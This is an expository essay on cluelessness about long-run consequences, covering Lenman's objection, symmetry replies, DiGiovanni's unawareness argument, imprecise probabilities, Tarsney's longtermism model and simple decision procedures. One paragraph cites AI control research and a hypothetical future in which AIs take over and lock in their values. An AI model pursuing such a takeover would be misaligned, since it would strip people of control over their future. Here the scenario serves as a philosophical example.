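Flexibility is valuable only if the agent expects to choose well later. Odysseus had himself tied to the mast because he expected to choose badly once he heard the Sirens. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extends Kreps's model to agents that sometimes prefer to commit themselves.

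Over long periods, the person making the later choice may also have different aims. Witsenhausen (1974), in *On The Uncertainty of Future Preferences*, calls this an often overlooked difficulty in long-range planning and lists political and psychological changes among its causes. Suppose the founder of a charity can fix its spending plan now, which is worth 7.6, or leave the decision to future trustees. By the founder's standards, their decision will be worth 10 if they still share the founder's aims and nothing if they do not. Leaving it to them is better if the chance that they will share those aims is above 76%. If there is a 1% chance each year that the trustees permanently abandon the founder's aims, leaving the decision to them is better only if they will make it within 27 years.

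## Whether very long-run effects can be estimated at all

The charity's founder in the last section could at least assign a yearly probability to the trustees changing their aims. An agent may not know whether an act makes consequences centuries away better or worse. Some philosophers conclude that people have no adequate basis for judging which of two acts has the better overall consequences, a condition they call cluelessness. Others think an ordinary estimate of the near-term effects is still a sound basis for choosing.

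### Lenman's argument

James Lenman raised the problem in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) as an objection to consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Chappell's *The Cluelessness Objection* (2023) reconstructs the argument from three premises: nobody has any idea what the long-term effects of their acts will be, those effects determine what people ought to do if consequentialism is true, and an adequate moral theory must be able to guide action. The conclusion is that consequentialism is not adequate.

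The first premise depends on how small changes spread. Someone who decides to drive to work delays other drivers by a few seconds. Eventually this changes when some couple conceives, so a different child is born, and that child alters the timing of other conceptions. In one of the examples, a doctor saves a pregnant woman who turns out to be an ancestor of Hitler.

Suppose that saving a life is worth 1, and that the unforeseeable effects add a normally distributed amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1,000. Saving the life then leads to a better total only 50.04% of the time. Lenman compares the foreseeable benefit to a drop in the ocean.

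### The reply that the unforeseeable effects cancel

In this example, the expected utility of saving the life is still 1, because the good and bad unforeseeable effects cancel in expectation, even though they almost never actually cancel. Chappell adds that the strength of a reason depends on the size of the expected benefit, not on its share of everything at stake. As the safe and risky options showed, it also doesn't depend on which act will probably turn out better.

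Lenman objects that this reply needs a principle of indifference, which treats possibilities as equally likely by default. Such principles are controversial, partly because the probabilities they assign can depend on how one divides up the possibilities. Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, answers that a restricted principle is enough in what she calls simple cases. Thorstad and Mogensen (2020), in *Heuristics for clueless agents*, describe such a case. Helping an elderly woman across the street might disturb the traffic so that a future dictator is conceived, but it might just as easily prevent the conception. Swapping helping and not helping leaves the evidence unchanged, so the agent has no reason to expect more dictators from either act.

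Lenman also thinks it makes no sense to treat an act with unknown and perhaps enormous effects like an act known to make no difference. Chappell replies that an agent should feel very differently about the two and want information much more in the first case, but that this need not change how the agent ranks the acts.

### When the reasons point both ways

Greaves contrasts simple cases with complex ones, in which the agent has some reasons to think one act is systematically better in the long run, other reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Chappell's example is preventing child deaths from malaria. If this causes a lasting increase in population, some people will expect the long-run effect to be good and others bad, because of overcrowding. The effect is not random, so the symmetry argument doesn't apply.

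Suppose that a shipment of bed nets has a near-term benefit of 1, and that its effect on population is worth +1,000 if a larger population is good and −1,000 if it is bad. If the probability that it is good is *p*, the nets are worth

1 + 1,000 × (2*p* − 1),

which is negative if *p* is below 49.95%. Nobody can estimate *p* that finely. Setting it at exactly 50% would let the near-term benefit decide, but the agent has no evidence for that figure over 49.9%.

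Thorstad and Mogensen think many ordinary decisions are like this. People can usually list many possible long-run effects of an act and say something about how likely they are. It would be a striking coincidence if the reasons for and against the act balanced exactly. They note that Greaves's examples include how much to spend on clothes and whether to give up caffeine.

Chappell's second reply, which does not use indifference, is that the agent should keep its initial estimate of +1 until somebody shows that a different estimate is better. Pointing out that some effects are unknown does not show this. The reply is reasonable when the agent knows nothing about the omitted effects. It is less convincing for the nets, because the agent already knows of one large effect and would be valuing it at zero by keeping the estimate at +1.

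### DiGiovanni's argument from unawareness

An agent that could draw a representative sample of possible futures would avoid most of this difficulty. It would still be uncertain which future would occur, but its sample would contain the good and bad effects of each act in roughly the right proportions. In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that people have no such sample. In the essay *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) restates the argument in three premises about impartial altruism, which gives weight to everyone's welfare, however distant.

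1. To justify preferring act A to act B on impartial grounds, people must have reason to expect that an idealized version of themselves, able to weigh all the possible consequences, would assign A the higher expected value.
2. If their understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, they have no argument that the idealized version would rank A above B, below it or level with it.
3. Their understanding is in fact that coarse for any pair of acts.

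He concludes that nobody is justified in preferring one act to another on these grounds. People can still choose for other reasons, such as honesty or compassion.

DiGiovanni gives two main reasons for the third premise. First, people discover possibilities through their own interests, chance conversations and the ideas of their community. A bias towards action may lead them to think of futures in which intervening helps, while some kinds of risk aversion may do the opposite, and nobody knows the net effect. Second, the possibilities people do think of are too broad to value. Dividing them up helps only a little, because each further yes-or-no feature can double the number of categories, and people must still value each one.

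DiGiovanni's case study is research on AI control, which aims to prevent AI systems from disempowering people. He considers a future in which AIs take over, lock in their own values and settle space. In his range of estimates, the research could lower the probability of that future by as much as 2 percentage points, or raise it by as much as 1 point by speeding up AI development or making companies complacent. He says that he made up these numbers and that nobody has grounds for a narrower range. The second claim matters because someone with good evidence that the research lowers the probability by at least 0.1 points would know the direction of this effect.

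### From a biased sample to no verdict

An agent can still reach a verdict from an unrepresentative sample if it knows how the sample is biased. In importance sampling, the agent draws an unrepresentative sample on purpose and corrects it with weights. Suppose a town is considering a canal and has thought of eight good long-run effects and five bad ones, all of the same size. If the town knows that it usually notices 80% of good effects and 50% of bad ones, it can infer that there are probably about ten of each, and the canal's apparent advantage disappears.

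Suppose the town knows only that each rate is between 50% and 80%. Then there are between 10 and 16 good effects and between 6.25 and 10 bad ones, so at worst they balance. If the rates could be as low as 40%, the net effect is between −2.5 and +13.75, and the town can't tell whether the canal does more good than harm. But if it had thought of twelve good effects instead of eight, the net effect would be at least +2.5, even with the wider range. The town can conclude that the canal does more good than harm whenever the ratio of good effects to bad ones on its list is greater than the ratio of the highest possible rate to the lowest.

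The argument therefore works only if the bias could be large compared with the evidence, which is plausible for the very distant future. The town may have no chance of noticing some kinds of effect, and weighting the effects it does list cannot correct for the missing ones. A single unlisted effect could also be larger than all the listed ones together. The error from omitting branches is their total probability times the gap in average utility between them and the included branches. An agent can often limit both quantities for the next ten years, but not for the next million.

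DiGiovanni makes a related argument against cancellation. When people discover a new way an act could do harm, they should change their expectations about the possibilities they have not yet discovered, so they can no longer assume symmetry. But an estimate can be reasonable now even if the next piece of evidence is sure to change it. Someone who treats every possible bias of a coin as equally likely should give heads a probability of 1/2, although the first toss will move this to 2/3 or 1/3. The argument is stronger against people who have already made several such discoveries and still assume symmetry.

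Robi Rahman drew the opposite conclusion in a comment on DiGiovanni's essay, arguing that people who learn from discoveries which way their estimates are biased should correct them and act on the corrected estimates. DiGiovanni answered that the discoveries suggest corrections in several directions, and that the overall correction is unclear.

### Imprecise probabilities and suspended judgement

An agent that cannot justify a single correction can use imprecise probabilities, a set of probability distributions that all fit its evidence. Under DiGiovanni's rule, act A is better than act B only if A has the higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. If neither act passes this test and their expected utilities are not equal under every distribution, the agent suspends judgement.

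This rule can rank two acts even if the agent is very uncertain about their value. Suppose act A is worth *x* + 1 and act B is worth *x*, where *x* could be anything from −100 to 100. The two ranges almost coincide, but A is better under every distribution of *x*. Uncertainty prevents a ranking only when it affects the acts differently.

For example, suppose the long-run value of act A minus that of act B could be anything from −100 to 100, and A is better by 1 in the near term. The total difference is between −99 and 101, so the agent suspends judgement, as it would without the near-term advantage. If the long-run effects cancelled, the difference would be exactly 1 and A would be better. Suspending judgement is therefore not the same as treating the acts as equally good.

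Thorstad and Mogensen argue that none of the proposed rules for choosing with imprecise probabilities works well for a clueless agent:

| Rule | Which acts the agent may choose | Result when the set of distributions is very wide |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Any act that is best under at least one distribution | It may do almost anything |
| Conservative | Only an act that is best under every distribution | It usually has no permissible act |
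| Supervaluationist | As the conservative rule, but acts that are best under only some distributions have no definite status | It gets no answer for most acts |
| Hurwicz | The act with the highest weighted sum of its lowest and highest expected utilities | Its choice depends only on the extremes |

One objection to the liberal rule is that it permits an agent to spend the day poisoning pigeons in the park instead of going to work. DiGiovanni would reply that other values can rule that out.

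Suspended judgement also makes decision trees harder to solve, because backward induction picks the option with the highest value at each decision node, and there may not be one. Suppose an agent prefers A with a small bonus to plain A, but cannot rank either against B. It could swap A with the bonus for B, then swap B for plain A, and end up worse off than it started. According to DiGiovanni, this objection assumes that a choice may depend only on the part of the tree still ahead, which he finds less plausible than his own first premise. An agent that rejects this assumption can refuse the second swap because it remembers what it gave up, but it then needs to know how it reached a node in order to value it.

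An agent that can't rank two acts can sometimes still rank plans that involve them. Suppose funding a project has an unknown value *x* between −100 and 100, and a study is equally likely to raise or lower this value by 10. Funding the project only if the study is favourable is worth (*x* + 10)/2. Tossing a coin to decide, which also funds the project half the time, is worth *x*/2, so following the study is better by 5, whatever *x* is. But the agent still can't tell whether following the study is better than never funding the project, because the difference could be anywhere from −45 to +55.

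### Published replies

Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, announced that Elliott Thornley had won first prize, out of 76 entries, in an essay competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. Thornley's argument is about choosing acts at random. Suppose an agent has two distributions in its set. Act A is worth 10 under the first and 0 under the second, act B is worth 0 and 10, and act C is worth 4 under both. The agent cannot rank any two of these acts. But tossing a coin to choose between A and B is worth 5 under both distributions, so it is better than C, which justifies at least one impartial preference. One judge replied that this gives weak guidance, because an act that is best under one distribution may be terrible under another.

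Magnus Vinding, who shared second prize, objects that under DiGiovanni's rule a single distribution that ranks two acts differently from the rest can prevent a verdict. He suggests measuring how strongly the evidence favours an act, for example by taking the ranges of value for the act and its alternative, and dividing the difference between their midpoints by the sum of their half-widths. If an act is worth between −2 and 98 and the alternative is worth exactly 0, the score is 48/50, or 0.96. If the act is worth between −50 and 50, the score is zero. DiGiovanni's rule gives no verdict in either case. One judge doubted that the ends of such ranges are definite enough to calculate with.

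Other critics ask why the argument does not also apply to everyday decisions, in which people also overlook possibilities. DiGiovanni answers that people should suspend judgement when a comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. *The Train to Arbitraryland*, a reply on the same forum, objects that it is unclear which comparisons this covers. It also gives the contrived counterexample of a button that is guaranteed to have catastrophic consequences overall, which anyone would have an impartial reason not to press. DiGiovanni thinks people are probably clueless about every comparison at present, but that much more evidence and better models could change this.

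DiGiovanni also argues that people who try to improve the distant future have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their conclusions, so he expects more reversals. *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, another reply, argues that the thinker often already had the relevant facts but had not yet combined them, so an estimate is the current output of a limited reasoner. A chess program's evaluation can also change sign as it searches deeper, and its earlier estimates are still useful. But the program's designers can check its estimates against the results of games, while nobody can check an estimate of an act's total effect on the distant future.

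The same problem affects the argument that people should act on their best guess. Nate Soares is right that everyone has to choose something, but having to choose does not show that one act is better than another. Gregory Lewis argues that guesses about hard geopolitical questions have done better than chance, so guesses about long-run effects should too. But forecasters learn the answers to geopolitical questions within a few years, and DiGiovanni doubts that their skill carries over to long-run effects. *The Learning Trap* (dan.pandori, 2026) examines the question using simulated agents. Any such simulation must specify how often each kind of future occurs, which is part of what the two sides disagree about.

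Clifton (2025), in *Reasons-based choice and cluelessness*, suggests a way to choose without a best guess about long-run effects. Suppose a donor is deciding between a malaria charity and one that grants wishes to sick children. The direct effects favour the malaria charity. The donor also has many long-run reasons for each choice, but no principled way to weigh them. Clifton's proposal, which he does not fully endorse, is to give the long-run reasons a total weight of zero and choose based on the direct effects. The donor makes the same choice as under cancellation, but without claiming that the long-run effects are equal. If they discovered another long-run reason for the malaria charity, they could still give the long-run reasons a total weight of zero.

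DiGiovanni objects that the grouping is arbitrary. Suppose the donor is confident that the malaria charity slightly increases some long-run risk. They could treat that risk as the part they understand, put the lives saved into the group they cannot weigh, and choose the other charity. Clifton's proposal therefore needs a reason for grouping effects one way rather than another.

### Effects that fade and effects that last

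If the effects of an act faded, near-term estimates would be enough. For example, if an act's benefit halves every ten years, the first 50 years contain 97% of its total value. Lenman's examples show that actual effects can keep growing, because an act that changes who is born also changes who their descendants are, in every later generation. But expected utility depends on the effects an agent can predict, and those may still fade.

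Christian Tarsney models this kind of fading in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023). Longtermism is the view that people's choices should depend mainly on effects in the far future. In the model, an act slightly raises the probability of a lasting good state, such as the survival of civilization. Each year, an event that would erase the difference the act made, such as a later catastrophe that would have ended civilization anyway, has a constant probability *r*. The chance that the difference lasts *t* years is therefore about *e*^(−*rt*). If the good state is equally valuable every year, the act's expected value is the change in probability multiplied by the value of 1/*r* years in that state. 1/*r* is 100 years if *r* is 1%, and 10,000 years if *r* is 0.01%.

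Tarsney also considers a civilization that spreads through space. If it expands at a constant speed, the volume it occupies grows with the cube of time, and the total value is proportional to 1/*r*⁴, so reducing *r* to a tenth makes the act 10,000 times as valuable. Suppose an agent assigns a 99% probability to *r* being 1% and a 1% probability to it being 0.01%. If the yearly value is constant, the lower *r* accounts for about half of the expected total. With cubic growth, it accounts for more than 99.999%. Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism looks strong for an agent that simply maximizes expected value, but that it may depend on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs.

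Even if an act's effects last, the agent must still know whether they are good or bad overall. DiGiovanni credits Anni Leskelä with distinguishing two conditions for an act to do good. The outcome the agent aims for must really be better, and the act must make it more likely without side effects that outweigh the gain. Suppose an act moves 10 percentage points of probability from a bad future to a good one, and 1 point from the bad future to a terrible one. The act does more good than harm only if the difference in value between the bad and terrible futures is less than ten times the difference between the good and bad ones. An agent that can describe these futures only in broad terms may not know whether it is.

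Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, whom DiGiovanni quotes, think that no plausible amount of imprecision undermines the case for longtermism. They doubt that any reasonable set of probability distributions would include one on which reducing AI risk saves only 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni thinks they underestimate how often such efforts could backfire. Tarsney's model cannot settle this disagreement because it assumes the direction of the effect.

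### Procedures that ignore the long run

Thorstad and Mogensen accept that people often cannot tell which act has the higher expected value, and ask how people should then decide. They distinguish the rationality of an act from the rationality of the procedure that leads to it. An investor who buys the right shares because mysterious voices told him to has made a good choice by a bad procedure. A procedure can also be rational even if nobody knows whether the resulting act is best.

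They give three cases. Someone with a billion dollars to donate should gather a lot of evidence and model the long-run effects in detail. Someone with $500 should hand the decision to a better-equipped organization if possible, and otherwise use a much simpler model. Someone deciding whether to get up should gather no evidence and think briefly about the short-run effects.

Simple procedures save effort and can also be more accurate. Suppose an analyst predicts how long cars will last and adds the driver's weight to a model that already includes the make and design. The new variable carries little information, but the model can now fit more chance patterns in the data. A model's expected squared error is the sum of its variance, its squared bias and unavoidable noise. Leaving out a weak variable adds a little bias but can reduce the total error by removing more variance.

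The same reasoning shows when an agent can ignore long-run effects. Suppose the long-run difference between two acts has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10, and the agent's estimate of it has an error with a standard deviation of 100. Ignoring the difference gives an average squared error of 100, while taking the estimate at face value gives 10,000. Shrinking the estimate, as Smith and Winkler recommend, gives 99, so the estimate is hardly worth making. If the true difference also has a standard deviation of 100, ignoring it gives an error of 10,000 and shrinking the estimate gives 5,000. In that case, an agent with a billion dollars to spend should make the estimate.

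DiGiovanni objects that a rule of thumb gives no impartial reason for an act unless there is some reason to think the rule tracks the act's overall consequences. The calculation above partly supports him, because it assumes a mean of zero and known standard deviations, and an agent has no long-run results from which to estimate them. But Thorstad and Mogensen need to show only that a long investigation would be a poor way to decide, not that getting up early makes the distant future better.

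Ignoring long-run effects is much harder to defend when the agent knows whether they will be good or bad. Suppose a town builds a cheap landfill whose lining will fail in about 60 years and pollute the groundwater. The town cannot predict who will live there or what the damage will cost, but it knows that the leak will do harm and that a better lining would delay it. If it ignores the leak because the future is uncertain, it makes the same mistake as an agent that stops searching too early.

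Small predictable effects also matter more when many people use the same procedure, because they add up while independent random effects partly cancel. If a million people each ignore a predictable harm of 0.01, the total harm is 10,000.
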